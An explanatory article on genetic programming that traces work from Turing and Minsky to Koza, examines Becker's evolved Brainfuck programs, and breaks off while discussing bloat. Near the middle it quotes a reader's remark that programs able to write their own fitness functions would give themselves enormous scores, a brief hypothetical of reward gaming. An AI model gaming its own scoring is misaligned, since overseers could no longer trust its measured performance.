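# Genetic programming and self-improving programs: how software writes software, and why the wanted result is hard to specify

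## What it means for a program to write a program

In program synthesis, a person specifies what a program should do, and another program finds instructions that meet the specification. Genetic programming is the branch that borrows its method from biological evolution. The handbook chapter *Genetic Programming* defines it as the part of evolutionary computation that aims to produce an executable program. In newer systems, a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text, often writes the code, but the rest of the system has changed less than one might expect.

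A compiler also produces programs, by translating code that people can read into code that a processor can run. *Approaches and Assumptions of Self-Programming in Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* (Thórisson, Nivel and colleagues, 2012) excludes such tools from its definition of self-programming, because a compiler's input already contains everything the output will do. A synthesis system, by contrast, gets a goal and has to find the steps.

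### The cycle of proposing, running and scoring

Thórisson and colleagues define a program as a structure of actions that a machine can execute. The set of basic actions is usually fixed and often small. A specification is whatever a person gives the system to describe the result they want, such as a target output, a set of tests, a logical formula, or an English sentence. A candidate is a program that the system is trying out. Its score is a number that measures how well it met the specification when it ran, and the fitness function is the code that computes this score.

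Suppose the specification is a single test, which requires a program to return 4 when given 2 and 2. A program that adds its inputs passes, as does one that multiplies them or one that ignores them and always returns 4. A second test, which requires 15 when given 3 and 5, rules out all of these except the program that multiplies. The search uses only the tests, so it isn't guided by any intention that the person who wrote them left out.

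Most of these systems repeat a cycle in which they propose a candidate program, run it, score it, and keep or discard it. No person or machine needs to understand why a candidate works. Candidates can be generated at random, by altering a copy of an earlier program, or by a language model. A faulty candidate may loop forever or overwrite something it should not touch, so designers put a time limit on each run and confine it to a restricted environment. The evaluator is everything that runs and scores the candidates.

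### How many programs there are

If a machine can check an answer, it can in principle find one by trying every possible answer. In his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky called all such problems trivial in this sense, then explained why that doesn't help in practice.

The number of possible programs grows too quickly with length for a computer to test them all. Brainfuck, the language in which Kory Becker evolved short programs in 2013, has eight one-character instructions, so there are 8ⁿ strings of length n. A computer that tests a billion strings per second gets through length 10 in about one second. Length 20 takes it 37 years, and length 30 takes 39 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. At length 100 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ strings. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a million times faster could add fewer than seven instructions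 to the length it can search completely. Ruling out invalid strings doesn't help much either. Two of the eight characters are brackets that have to pair up, and fewer than one in a hundred strings of length 100 satisfies that rule, but that still leaves around 10⁸⁸.

The raw count overstates the difficulty in one way, because a search only has to find one program that works. If a fraction p of all candidates works, random guessing takes 1/p attempts on average, however large the space. If a task needs particular instructions in k particular places and the rest of the program does no harm, then p is 1 in 8ᵏ. For five places that is about 1 in 33,000, and a laptop will find a working program almost instantly. For fifteen it is about 1 in 35 trillion. Blind search therefore works well on tiny tasks but quickly becomes impractical as the number of required instructions grows.

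Turing (1950) thought that when there are many satisfactory answers, trying candidates at random is better than searching systematically, since a systematic search may begin in a huge stretch that contains none. In his own example, however, the systematic search is faster. He asked for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, which counting up from 51 reaches on the 31st try, while random draws would need about 150 tries on average. A worse fault, shared by both methods, is that they make no use of failed tries.

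### Why a graded score helps

A thief trying to open a lock with ten dials, each showing a digit from 0 to 9, faces 10¹⁰ combinations. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the thief can expect to try about half of them. But if it also displays how many dials are right, the thief can turn one dial at a time and keep any change that raises the count. Each dial then needs at most nine turns, so 91 trials, including the first, are enough.

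The difference is how much information each trial provides. Turing pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments given. A pass-or-fail test has the same limit, providing at most one bit per run and far less when failure was already nearly certain.

But Minsky argued that grading trials, however shrewdly, gives no advantage over exhaustive search unless the searcher can also pick new trials that resemble the good ones. The lock meets this condition because its dials are independent, so a combination with one more correct digit is one step closer to opening it. Where the condition holds, a machine can use hill-climbing, searching by trying small changes, moving in the direction that raises the score, and repeating until nothing improves. Minsky valued the method because the work it takes grows only roughly in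 proportion to the number of adjustable parts.

A small change to a program usually makes either no difference to its behavior or a large one. Changing an instruction that never runs has no effect, while deleting one instruction from a loop may stop the program from printing anything. Minsky named this the "mesa phenomenon", after the flat-topped hills of the American Southwest. A search that takes small steps spends much of its time on the flat, where it can't tell which changes are improvements. Minsky thought that on hard problems, finding any significant peak was a greater difficulty than getting stuck on a false one, which was what most people worried about. The designer of a synthesis system therefore needs a score with intermediate grades and a way of storing programs so that a small change to the stored form often makes a small change in behavior.

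### The genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, whereas a hill-climber follows only one. John Holland laid out the method in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975). By the time Grefenstette edited the *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications* (1985), he could cite uses from image processing to machine learning.

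1. Create a population of random candidates.
2. Run each candidate and give it a score.
3. Stop if a candidate meets the target or if time has run out, and return the best one.
4. Select parents, favoring candidates with higher scores.
5. Make new candidates from the parents by crossover, which combines parts of two, and by mutation, which makes a random change to one.
6. Put the new candidates in place of the old population and go back to step 2.

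Keeping a population of partly good candidates lets the search continue when one of them reaches a dead end. Crossover can also, in principle, combine a useful piece of one parent with a useful piece of another. Genetic programming applies the same procedure to programs instead of lists of numbers. This adds a difficulty, because a piece cut from one program may be meaningless inside another.

### Three things that "self-improving" can mean

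People use the phrase "a program that writes a program" for quite different activities. A system may write a new program from a specification alone. It may start with working code and look for a version that runs faster or lacks a particular bug. Or it may change the program that does the improving, so that the rules for proposing, selecting or scoring candidates can also change.

A genetic algorithm that evolves a sorting program from random code is writing a new program. If it starts from a working sorting program and selects for speed, it is improving an existing one. The genetic algorithm itself stays the same in both cases. To change itself, the algorithm must also be able to rewrite, say, its own mutation rule, and keep the new rule when later searches go better. Testing this kind of change takes far more computation. One run is enough to time a sorting program, but judging a new mutation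 rule requires running enough complete searches with it to rule out luck.

Thórisson and colleagues make a similar distinction with three levels of self-programming. At level one, a system builds programs out of a fixed set of basic actions. At level two, it also invents new basic actions. At level three, it changes the principles by which it makes programs, which corresponds to changing the improver. They warn that each added level makes a system more flexible but also less stable and harder to analyze, and that without good principles to guide the changes, the system may well do worse than an ordinary program.

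If a machine's rules are supposed to describe everything it will ever do, it is a puzzle how the machine can change them. Turing answered that the rules that change in learning are more modest ones, with only "an ephemeral validity", and he suggested the Constitution of the United States as a parallel. Thórisson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by noting that the regress of rules changing other rules has to stop at some level. Something always stays fixed while the rest changes, even if it is only the interpreter that runs the code.

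### From the child machine to genetic programming

Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might program a machine to play his imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in written conversation, if none of their work had to be thrown away. This estimate led him to propose programming a "child machine" and educating it instead. An experimenter would teach one such machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. In Turing's analogy with evolution, the structure of the machine is the hereditary material, changes to it are mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. He hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation that fixes it. Genetic programming,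 which came later, lacks that advantage because its mutations are random and only its selection is informed. Turing taught one child machine a few things, but by his own account the experiment was not really a success.

Friedberg (1958) put a cruder version on a real computer. He was a medical student who had spent the previous summer at IBM's research center in Poughkeepsie. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Friedberg Finds Computer Shows Ability to 'Learn'*, he used an IBM 704 there to simulate a small imaginary computer called Herman, with a "teacher" and a "learner" attached. Minsky's survey describes the procedure. A generator filled Herman's memory with a random program of 64 instructions, which was then tested on a task such as computing the AND of two bits, which is 1 only if both are 1. Each success raised the chance that the successful program's instructions would appear again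 in the same locations. The method had no population or crossover, and searched for good instructions more or less independently at each memory location.

Herman learned to solve some extremely simple problems, but by Minsky's figure it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Campaigne (1959), in *Some experiments in machine learning*, put the number of errors before the first success at several hundred thousand, on one of the simplest tasks that Friedberg could imagine. He also reasoned that if one program in several hundred thousand does the first task, and the same fraction of those also does a second, then finding a program that does both would take several hundred thousand times as many errors. He guessed that this would take a million computer hours.

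Minsky blamed the mesas for the learning machine doing so much worse than guessing, and Friedberg and his colleagues gave partly the same explanation. The machine changed one instruction at a time, and these steps were too small to leave the flat ground, while a random guesser at least lands somewhere new each time. In a follow-up, *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) modified the generator and the scoring, and gave the machine some useful instructions to start with. Its performance rose until it was only a little worse than chance. Runs that scored individual instructions generally did better than runs that didn't, and they concluded that such scoring can help a machine learn.

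Minsky did not accept this. He argued that each modification had simply made the search take larger steps, which made it more random and so brought it nearer to chance. He wanted to see a better-than-chance result before discussing whether the learning worked. He seems to be right, because comparing two versions of one machine cannot show that either beats guessing. His deeper objection was that credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, rather than to single instructions. The clear success in the follow-up came from splitting a problem into parts and solving them in turn, without reinforcement. Friedberg himself told The Harvard Crimson that he was about as close to his ultimate goals as the first person to notice that paper sticks to a comb was to discovering radio.

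Cramer (1985), then at Texas Instruments, found a way to let a search handle groups of instructions. He wanted a representation in which every random change still gives a well-formed program. Random changes to the characters of a Fortran program, for example, have almost no chance of doing this. He first stored a program as a plain list of integers. Any list that was long enough could be decoded into a program, apart from a few that referred to themselves circularly. But one mutation near the top could ruin everything below it, and a useful stretch of the list lost its meaning if it moved by a single place. So he stored programs as trees, in which each statement contains the statements that depend on it, and let crossover exchange whole branches. A branch is roughly the kind of functional group to which Minsky had wanted to assign credit.

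Cramer's test task was multiplication. The language could add 1 to a variable, set a variable to zero, copy one variable to another, run two statements in sequence and repeat a statement a given number of times, so a program could multiply two numbers by adding 1 inside a loop within a loop. Cramer gave a program some credit if any variable changed, more if an output depended on an input, still more if an input was a factor of an output, and the most if an output was the product of two inputs. With populations of fifty and a limit of thirty generations, runs with this graded scoring produced multiplication programs 72% more often than control runs in which everything short of correct multiplication got the same low score.

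That is decent small-scale evidence for graded scores. Cramer gives neither the number of runs nor the success rates behind the percentage, and he remarks that in this language it is difficult *not* to produce multiplication, so the task was easy even for the control runs. He arrived at the grading scheme after "much experimentation", and the fitness function already contained some of the knowledge of how to multiply.

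Earlier work still lacked breadth. John Koza, who had studied at the University of Michigan, where Holland taught, supplied it in *Genetic Programming: On the Programming of Computers by Means of Natural Selection* (1992). A misplaced comma can break a program, so few readers would have believed that random changes to code could lead anywhere. Koza used the book's more than 800 pages to persuade them with many examples. In the five years before it appeared, he and his team had published solutions to 81 problems from across artificial intelligence and machine learning, many of which other researchers had tackled with purpose-built methods. He recast each problem as a search for a computer program and applied the same evolutionary technique to all of them, but a person still had to write a separate fitness function for each one.

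## The 2013 experiment: evolving programs in an eight-instruction language

Twenty-one years after Koza's book, Kory Becker, a software developer, used a genetic algorithm to write programs in a hobby project. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Write Self-Modifying/Improving Programs* (Becker, January 2013) describes the system and includes the programs it found. The shortest are a few dozen characters long, so a reader can work out by hand what they do.

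### Why BASIC and C failed

In the late 1990s Becker tried to produce BASIC programs with a generator built from simple if-then-else rules. BASIC has many instructions, which gives a generator too many ways to combine them. Some instructions are also dangerous to run at random, such as one that can format the computer's hard disk. Attempts with C, C++ and a few other languages went no better. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, reported that these early programs "nearly worked", but according to Becker the approach never produced a working program.

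Becker put much of the blame on the languages, which were designed for people. *AI Programmer* (Becker and Gottschlich, 2017), a later paper on the same system, explains that every extra keyword enlarges the space to search. Type rules, such as those that stop a programmer from adding a number to a name, catch human mistakes but give a random generator more ways to fail. This is plausible, but the early attempts also differed from the later ones in using hand-written rules and no evolution. Becker's first success combined a genetic algorithm and neural networks with a home-made language of a few instructions, such as add, subtract and loop, but it could do only simple arithmetic. Assembly language, which is close to what the processor runs, still allowed too many combinations, so Becker then tried Brainfuck.

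### The eight instructions

Urban Müller, a Swiss student, designed Brainfuck (BF) in 1993 to be as small as possible. A BF program works on a row of memory cells, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255 and starting at 0. A pointer marks the current cell. The middle column of the table is part of Becker's system, which uses it when the search turns numbers into code.

| Instruction | Range of numbers that decode to it | What it does |
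|---|---|---|
| `>` | 0 to 0.125 | Moves the pointer one cell to the right |
| `<` | 0.125 to 0.25 | Moves the pointer one cell to the left |
| `+` | 0.25 to 0.375 | Adds 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | 0.375 to 0.5 | Subtracts 1 from the current cell |
| `.` | 0.5 to 0.625 | Outputs the current cell |
| `,` | 0.625 to 0.75 | Reads one byte of input into the current cell |
| `[` | 0.75 to 0.875 | Jumps past the matching `]` if the current cell is 0 |
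| `]` | 0.875 to 1 | Jumps back to the matching `[` unless the current cell is 0 |

The two brackets make a loop. In `++[>+++<-]>.` the first cell starts at 2, and each pass through the loop adds 3 to the second cell and subtracts 1 from the first. After two passes the first cell is at 0, so the loop ends and the program outputs the 6 in the second cell. On a screen, a number appears as the character with that code, so 104 prints "h" and 105 prints "i". Cells also wrap around, so 255 plus 1 gives 0, and 0 minus 1 gives 255.

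Becker saw it as an advantage that BF is Turing complete, meaning that a BF program can carry out any computation that any other program can, given unlimited time and memory. This guarantees that a suitable program exists, but doesn't make a search more likely to find one. The small instruction set matters much more to the search.

### From a list of numbers to a running program

The genome is a list of numbers between 0 and 1. Each number, or gene, decodes to one instruction according to the ranges in the table. The list 0.70, 0.05, 0.70 becomes `,>,`, which reads two inputs into neighboring cells. All eight ranges have the same width, so a random gene is equally likely to become any instruction. Becker and Gottschlich suggest trying unequal ranges in future work.

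A run begins with about 100 random genomes. Most of the resulting programs crash or print nothing, and the system discards them in favor of any that print something. It then picks parents by roulette selection. CodeProject, a programming tutorial site, describes this as a wheel on which fitter candidates take up a larger share, so a spin usually lands on a good candidate but sometimes on a poor one. In Becker and Gottschlich's illustration of crossover, a child inherits its parent's first five instructions. Mutation changes the numbers that encode the instructions. Changing a gene from 0.24 to 0.26 turns a `<` into a `+`, while a gene changed from 0.14 to 0.24 still decodes to `<`.

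Becker wrote an interpreter, a program that carries out BF instructions one at a time, and built it into the search program to run the candidates. This is faster than calling an outside compiler for every candidate. It also lets the scoring code read a candidate's memory as well as its output, and prevents the candidate from accessing the rest of the computer. The search program spread the runs over several processor cores and saved its state every 10,000 generations so it could resume after a shutdown.

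Some candidate programs never finish. The three-character program `+[]`, for example, sets a cell to 1 and then loops until the cell becomes 0, which never happens. Kelly (2013), in *FYI*, a discussion of the experiment on the mailing list for the Python programming language, guessed that Becker stopped such programs after a certain time. The 2017 paper instead describes a limit on the number of instructions, and the scoring code can take points off a program that reaches it. Because the limit counts instructions rather than time, a program gets the same score on a slow computer as on a fast one.

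When a candidate program crashes, the interpreter keeps whatever the program has already printed, so a genome can end in gibberish without losing points. The program for "I love all humans" came from a genome of 300 genes and needed only the first 209.

### The score

For each position in the target text, the fitness function compares the code of the character that the program printed with the code of the character Becker wanted:

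score = sum over positions of (256 − |printed code − wanted code|)

A correct character earns 256 points, and a wrong one loses one point for each step between its character code and the correct code. For the target "hi", with codes 104 and 105, a perfect score is 512. A program that prints "hh" gets 256 for the first letter and 256 − |104 − 105| = 255 for the second, for a total of 511. A program that prints only "h" gets 256, and one that prints nothing gets 0.

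Like the count on the lock with ten dials, this score gives credit for partial success, but it barely distinguishes programs that are nearly right. Take four programs, one that prints nothing and three that print "h", "ih" and "hh". The last two score 510 and 511, so if shares of the roulette wheel are proportional to scores, each gets almost exactly 40% of the wheel.

The formula does not score anything printed after the last wanted character, and the published programs for "hi" and "hello" keep printing past that point. For "I love all humans", Becker and Gottschlich gave up to 10 extra points for output of the right length. The phrase has 17 characters, so a perfect score was 17 × 256 + 10 = 4,362.

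### What the search found

The 2017 paper lists 24 programs. The table below gives some of them, with times rounded from seconds.

| Task | Generations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Print "hi" | 5,700 | 52 seconds |
| Print "Hi!" | 1,219,400 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| Print "hello" | 252,000 | 29 minutes |
| Print "I love all humans" | 6,057,200 | 10 hours |
| Add two numbers | 92,400 | 45 minutes |
| Reverse a string | 2,600 | 49 seconds |
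| Continue a Fibonacci sequence | 151,900 | 6 hours 4 minutes |

Capitalizing "hi" and adding an exclamation mark multiplied the number of generations by more than 200. Becker attributes this to the character codes. The codes for "h" and "i" are consecutive, so a single `+` turns "h" into "i", while the codes for "H", "i" and "!" are far apart, at 72, 105 and 33.

At 100 programs per generation, the ten-hour search for "I love all humans" ran about 606 million programs, or roughly 17,000 per second. The resulting program is simple. It opens with `+[>+<+++]`, a loop in which the first cell starts at 1 and gains 3 on every pass. After 85 passes, the first cell wraps around to 0 and the second cell holds 85. Twelve subtractions bring the second cell to 73, which prints "I". The program then raises the first cell to 32, the code for a space, and returns to that cell to print each space. It reaches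 the remaining letters by counting up or down from the previous one: up 3 from "l" to "o", up 7 to "v", down 17 to "e", and so on.

A program with this structure suits the search because changes to later code don't affect the letters that earlier code prints. Once the first part prints "I love", the search can work on the rest of the text from left to right.

Minsky wanted to see a learning machine beat chance before he would discuss how it learned. That is easy to show for the longest text, which took 606 million program runs. Printing 17 random bytes at a time would take about 10⁴¹ tries on average to produce it. The result for "hi" is much less impressive, because the search took about 570,000 runs, while two random bytes are right once in 65,536 tries. This comparison is rough because random programs rarely print random bytes, and Becker did not run the blind search of BF programs that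 would settle it.

The paper also gives only one generation count and one time for each task, so readers can't tell how much these vary between runs. The numbers for the printing tasks are identical in the 2013 article and the 2017 paper, except for a misprint and some rounding. A search that depends on random choices is very unlikely to take exactly 6,057,200 generations twice, so the later paper must be reporting the original runs. It lists an Intel i7 at 2.7 GHz for all experiments, whereas Becker's project page, primaryobjects (2013), *AI-Programmer*, lists an older Core 2 Quad at 2.5 GHz. Neither discrepancy affects whether the programs work. But the times are anecdotal, and reliable success rates came only later, when researchers at Google Brain ran repeated trials in the same language.

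### How "reddit" got stuck

When Becker asked for a program that prints "reddit", the search kept getting stuck at a local maximum, a program that scores better than any other one change away. Escaping it required first moving to a lower-scoring program, which selection disfavors. Becker suspected that the length of the word or the position of the two d's caused the problem.

At that time, mutation could only replace one instruction with another. This causes trouble even with the target "hi". Suppose a program has brought a cell to 104 and then contains `..`, so that it prints "hh" and scores 511. It needs only a `+` between the two dots, but replacement can't insert one. Replacement can turn the second dot into a `+`, but then the program prints only "h" and its score falls to 256. A second mutation would then have to turn the next instruction into a dot before selection removed the program.

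Becker solved the problem by adding two kinds of mutation. Insertion adds an instruction and shifts the rest of the genome along by one place, and deletion removes one and shifts the rest back. With insertion, the step from "hh" to "hi" takes one change and the score never falls. The search for "reddit" then succeeded after 195,000 generations, in about 22 minutes. Becker doesn't report repeated runs with and without the new mutations, so luck may have played a part, but the explanation fits the limits of replacement.

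The evolved program prints the first "d", executes a `-` and a `+` that cancel each other, and then prints the second "d". After printing "i", it reaches the end of a loop and returns to the loop's start. The instruction that printed "r" on the first pass now prints the final "t", because the cell's value has increased by 2.

### Programs that take input

By 2017 Becker had evolved programs that compute something from user input, as well as programs that print a fixed text. The person running the system supplies several examples, and a candidate's score is the sum of its scores on them. For addition, the scoring code gives a candidate two numbers, reads its answer, and awards 256 minus the absolute difference between the answer and the correct sum. It can also give a bonus to programs that request input at the right moment.

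After 92,400 generations, this produced a program of 13 instructions, `,>,-[-<+>]<+.`, which adds 3 and 4 as follows.

| Instructions | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| `,` reads the first number | 3 | 0 |
| `>,` moves right and reads the second | 3 | 4 |
| `-` subtracts 1 | 3 | 3 |
| First pass through `[-<+>]` | 4 | 2 |
| Second pass | 5 | 1 |
| Third pass | 6 | 0 |
| `<+` moves left and adds 1 | 7 | 0 |
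| `.` outputs the first cell | 7 | 0 |

The loop moves the second number into the first cell one unit at a time. A person would leave out the `-` before the loop and the `+` after it, since they cancel out even when the second number is 0. In that case, the `-` turns the 0 into 255, the loop adds 255 to the first cell, and the final `+` brings the total added to 256, which wraps the cell back to its original value.

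With inputs of 200 and 100, the second cell goes down to 99 and the loop runs 99 times. The first cell reaches 255 after 55 passes and becomes 0 on the next one. The remaining 43 passes take it to 43, and the last `+` makes it 44. The correct sum is 300, which is too large for a cell, so the result wraps around to 300 − 256 = 44.

Becker's examples probably included no sum above 255. For a sum of 300, the scoring code would have compared the program's output, 44, with 300 and awarded 256 − 256 = 0 points. A program that outputs a single byte can never match 300, so one such example would have made a perfect score impossible, and the search would have run until someone stopped it. If sums wrap around at 256, though, the program is right for every pair of one-byte numbers. There are 65,536 such pairs, too many to store in 13 instructions.

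The program for reversing a string, `+->,>,[>+,],,,,-<[.+<]`, took 2,600 generations to evolve, fewer than the program that prints "hi". It first moves one cell to the right, leaving a 0 at the left end. Then it reads one character per cell until it receives a 0, steps back, and prints the characters from right to left until it reaches the 0 at the left end, so "abc" becomes "cba". The four commas in the middle read input that the program never uses. Unlike printing a greeting, reversing text doesn't require the search to find particular character codes. Addition doesn't either, and eleven instructions would be enough for each of these two tasks, yet addition took 35 times as many generations as reversal. Each task was run only once, so the difference could come from the score or from chance.

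The paper's largest program in plain BF has 650 instructions. It prints "hi" if the user enters 1, "z" for 2 and "bye" for 3, and the search found it only with some hand-made bonuses. Becker and Gottschlich give the number of generations as 446,200 in their text and 46,200 in their table, so one must be a typing error.

### A larger language for longer programs

The time needed to evolve a program rose steeply with the length of its output, so Becker extended the language in 2015. The new dialect, BrainPlus, has instructions that set a cell directly to a multiple of 16. A program can then reach 108, the code for "l", with one instruction for 96 and twelve additions, without an opening loop. BrainPlus also has functions, stretches of code that a program can call from several places. A mutation that improves a function takes effect everywhere the program calls it, and the genome can be shorter.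 On the project page, Becker suggests a genome length of 50 for programs that use functions.

With this dialect, the search found a program that reads two starting numbers and prints the Fibonacci numbers that follow, where each is the sum of the two before it. It stops at 233, because the next one, 377, doesn't fit in a byte. The search took seven hours according to Hackaday's *Genetic Algorithm Programmer Gets Functions* and about six according to the 2017 paper.

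Becker and Gottschlich call the Fibonacci program a profound advancement because it combines input, addition, output and repetition. It clearly goes beyond printing a greeting. But part of the gain came from the instructions Becker chose to add in BrainPlus, which provide operations that a search in plain BF would have to discover. BrainPlus programs also don't run on a standard BF interpreter.

### Whether the programs modify themselves

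The title of the 2013 article calls the programs self-modifying and self-improving, and the project page describes the system as a genetic algorithm "with self modifying code". In the ordinary sense, a self-modifying program changes its own instructions, and nothing in the experiment did that.

The evolved programs can't overwrite their own code while running. BF keeps the program separate from the memory cells, and its eight instructions act only on the cells, the pointer, the input and output, or the place in the program from which execution continues. The experiment could have used a language that allows programs to overwrite themselves, such as Befunge, another deliberately awkward language from 1993.

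The search program, which Becker wrote in C#, changed the genomes but not itself. It applied the same rules for selection, crossover and mutation in every generation. When those rules proved inadequate for "reddit", Becker rewrote them. The system belongs at level one in Thórisson and colleagues' classification, where programs come from a fixed set of basic actions. BrainPlus moves it slightly toward level two, because an evolved function serves as a new action for the code that calls it, but Becker had to add function calls to the language first.

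The population did improve. Later generations scored higher than earlier ones, as they do in any genetic algorithm that works. The 2017 paper drops the word "self-modifying" and presents the system as a way to generate software.

That paper also claims that the system is the "first-of-its-kind". In Hackaday comments on the 2013 article, one reader had already pointed out that genetic programming was an established field with hundreds of papers and a yearly conference, and complained that Becker cited none of it. Another replied that hardly anyone had tried to evolve programs that print text rather than a number. The general idea was not new, since Cramer had evolved multiplication programs in 1985 in a language about as small as BF. When the Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference published a version of the paper, *AI programmer* (2021), the abstract no longer contained the claim.

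### Whether the answer was already in the score

Within a month of the first article, Angelico (2013) raised a different objection in *FYI*, arguing that the experiment was not artificial intelligence because the score was built around a specific target text, so whoever wrote the fitness function already had the answer. Kelly agreed and compared the system to Richard Dawkins's "weasel" program, a 1980s demonstration of natural selection that turns random letters into a line from *Hamlet* by keeping the copies that match it best. In Kelly's view, Becker's version differs only in passing the letters through a BF interpreter before comparing them.

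Angelico is right about the printing tasks. Anyone who has the target text can turn it into a BF program without search by writing, for each character, enough plus or minus signs to reach it from the previous one, and then a dot. For "hi" this gives 104 plus signs, a dot, another plus sign and another dot. After its opening loop, the program for "I love all humans" is almost exactly what this method would produce, and a computer can carry out the method in far less than ten hours.

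However, Kelly's comparison makes the search sound easier than it was. In the weasel program, the candidate is the output text itself, so changing one letter leaves the others alone. In a BF program, an extra `+` just before the "I" would also shift the 13 other letters that the program prints from the same cell, and a misplaced bracket can wipe out all the output. The interpreter makes the connection between genome and score much less direct, although the output is no more useful than the weasel program's.

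The programs that take input partly answer the objection. The score for addition depends on the correct sums for a few examples, and from these the search found a procedure that also works for pairs it had never tried. The reversal program likewise handles strings that were not among its examples. These results are small, but in both cases the search supplied a procedure that the score did not contain.

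Still, the line of C# that scores addition contains `input1 + input2`, so the computer could already add before the search began. Someone who had only a table of correct sums could have run the same search, and the evolved program would then have been useful. Becker's system also needs separate scoring code for each kind of task, such as adding, subtracting or reversing a string. Becker acknowledged in 2013 that writing a fitness function is "a bit like programming", and hoped that a future system might develop its own. A Hackaday reader objected that if programs could write their own fitness functions, the most successful would be those that gave themselves enormous scores.

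## How genetic programming represents, varies and selects programs

Becker stored programs as lists of numbers, altered them with crossover and a few kinds of mutation, and picked parents with roulette-wheel selection. Other designers have chosen differently at each step, and some of these choices greatly affect how often a search succeeds.

### Five ways to store a program

The table shows the expression (x + y)² in five forms that a search can work on.

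| Form | How it stores (x + y)² |
|---|---|
| Expression tree | `(* (+ x y) (+ x y))` |
| List of instructions | `R1 = x + y`, then `R0 = R1 * R1` |
| Stack program | `x y integer_add integer_dup integer_mult` |
| Graph | node 1 = add(x, y); node 2 = multiply(node 1, node 1); output = node 2 |
| Grammar choices | 1, 0, 2, 3, 0, 2, 3 |

Koza evolved expression trees written in the programming language Lisp. Functions such as + and * sit at the forks of the tree, and inputs and constants are its leaves. Any branch can replace any other and leave a well-formed program, as long as every function accepts every value it might receive. Ordinary division fails this condition when the divisor is 0, so Koza used a version that returns 1 in that case. Mixed data types cause more trouble, because a branch that produces text can't be multiplied.

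In linear genetic programming, a program is a list of instructions that read and write numbered memory locations called registers. A mutation can change or delete any line and the program will still run, because every register holds some value. Later lines can also reuse a stored result, whereas the tree in the table has to compute x + y twice. However, a bad edit to one line spoils every later line that depends on it. Becker's genomes are also linear, but a stray bracket can break them.

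Lee Spector and his colleagues designed the language Push for evolving programs. Push keeps a separate stack for each data type, and its instructions take their arguments from the tops of these stacks and put their results back there. If a mutation inserts the value `true` into the middle of a sum, the value goes onto the stack for truth values and the addition still uses the same numbers. An instruction whose arguments are missing does nothing. The only rule of syntax is that parentheses must balance, so nearly any edit gives a program that runs. Push programs can also manipulate code, and some make their own offspring. However, according to *Code Building Genetic Programming* (2020), they are hard to translate into an ordinary programming language, so they run only with a Push interpreter.

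Cartesian genetic programming, which grew out of Julian Miller and Peter Thomson's work on evolving digital circuits, stores a graph as a fixed-length list of integers. The integers specify each node's function and which earlier nodes supply its inputs. Because inputs come only from earlier nodes, mutation can't create a circular definition, but the standard form also can't express loops. Many nodes may not be connected to the output, so they have no effect.

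A grammar lists the permitted ways to build each part of a program, and the genome records which ones to use. In the table, 0 means "add two expressions", 1 means "multiply two expressions", and 2 and 3 stand for x and y. Every result is well formed, and a person can write a grammar that produces correctly typed code in an ordinary programming language. Small changes to the genome can still have large effects. If the second integer changes from 0 to 2, the program becomes x * x and the last four integers are unused. Cramer's lists of integers had much the same weakness.

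### Crossover on two expressions

Suppose the parents are `(x + 3) * y` and `x − (y * y)`. Crossover picks a random branch in each, here the `3` in the first and `y * y` in the second. It then copies the first parent, replacing the `3` with `y * y`.

```
  Parent 1          Parent 2          Child

     *                 -                 *
    / \               / \               / \
   +   y             x   *             +   y
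  / \                   / \           / \
 x   3                 y   y         x   *

/ \

y   y
```

The child is (x + y * y) * y. Cutting the same two expressions as text could have joined `(x +` to `* y)`, which is not a valid expression.

With x = 2 and y = 3, the parents return 15 and −7, and the child returns 33. The transplanted branch equals 9 in both places, but the second parent subtracts it from x, while the child adds it to x and multiplies the sum by y. A branch's effect on the result therefore depends on the surrounding code.

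More than half the nodes in a tree of two-argument functions are leaves, so choosing crossover points with equal probability would mostly swap single inputs and constants. Koza therefore chose function nodes 90% of the time. Mutation can replace a branch of a tree with a new random one or with a smaller piece of itself, or swap one function for another.

### Why most edits hurt or do nothing

A well-formed program can still be useless. Replacing one instruction in the eleven-instruction version of Becker's addition program, `,>,[-<+>]<.`, with any of the seven others gives 77 possible programs, none of which adds correctly. Changing the `+` to `-`, for example, gives a program that subtracts. In Becker's program for reversing text, by contrast, any of the four unused commas can become a `+` or a `-` without changing the output.

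Larger programs follow the same pattern. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024), a study of which parts of evolved trees matter, cites several experiments in which crossover and mutation made programs worse more often than better, and a large share of crossovers left the score unchanged. The instructions in a working program depend on one another, so a random change usually disrupts something unless it falls on inactive code, which doesn't affect the result.

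Mutations that have no immediate effect can still help a search later. If a Cartesian program has a node that its output doesn't use, mutations can rewrite that node for many generations without changing the score. Another mutation may then connect the node to the output, putting all the accumulated changes into effect at once. The search can therefore make a large change without passing through a series of worse programs. Nothing guides the changes while the node is inactive, so most of them will be useless.

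This kind of drift requires a selection rule that accepts children with the same score as their parents. Accepting ties lets a search cross the flat top of one of Minsky's mesas and try changes from other places, instead of staying where it is until a change improves the score. *Neutral genetic drift* (Turner and Miller, 2015) reports experiments with Cartesian programs showing that drift can strongly help a search escape local optima.

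Researchers can turn selection off to see what mutation does by itself. Atkinson and colleagues did this with edits guaranteed to preserve a program's behavior, and found that such edits can change which regions of the search space later mutations reach. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) applies the method to edits by language models, which can also change the program's behavior.

### Why programs grow, and what to do about it

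Poli and colleagues define bloat as program growth "without (significant) return in terms of fitness", as quoted in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018). Bloated programs take longer to run and are harder to read. The search also wastes more of its mutations on code that does nothing.

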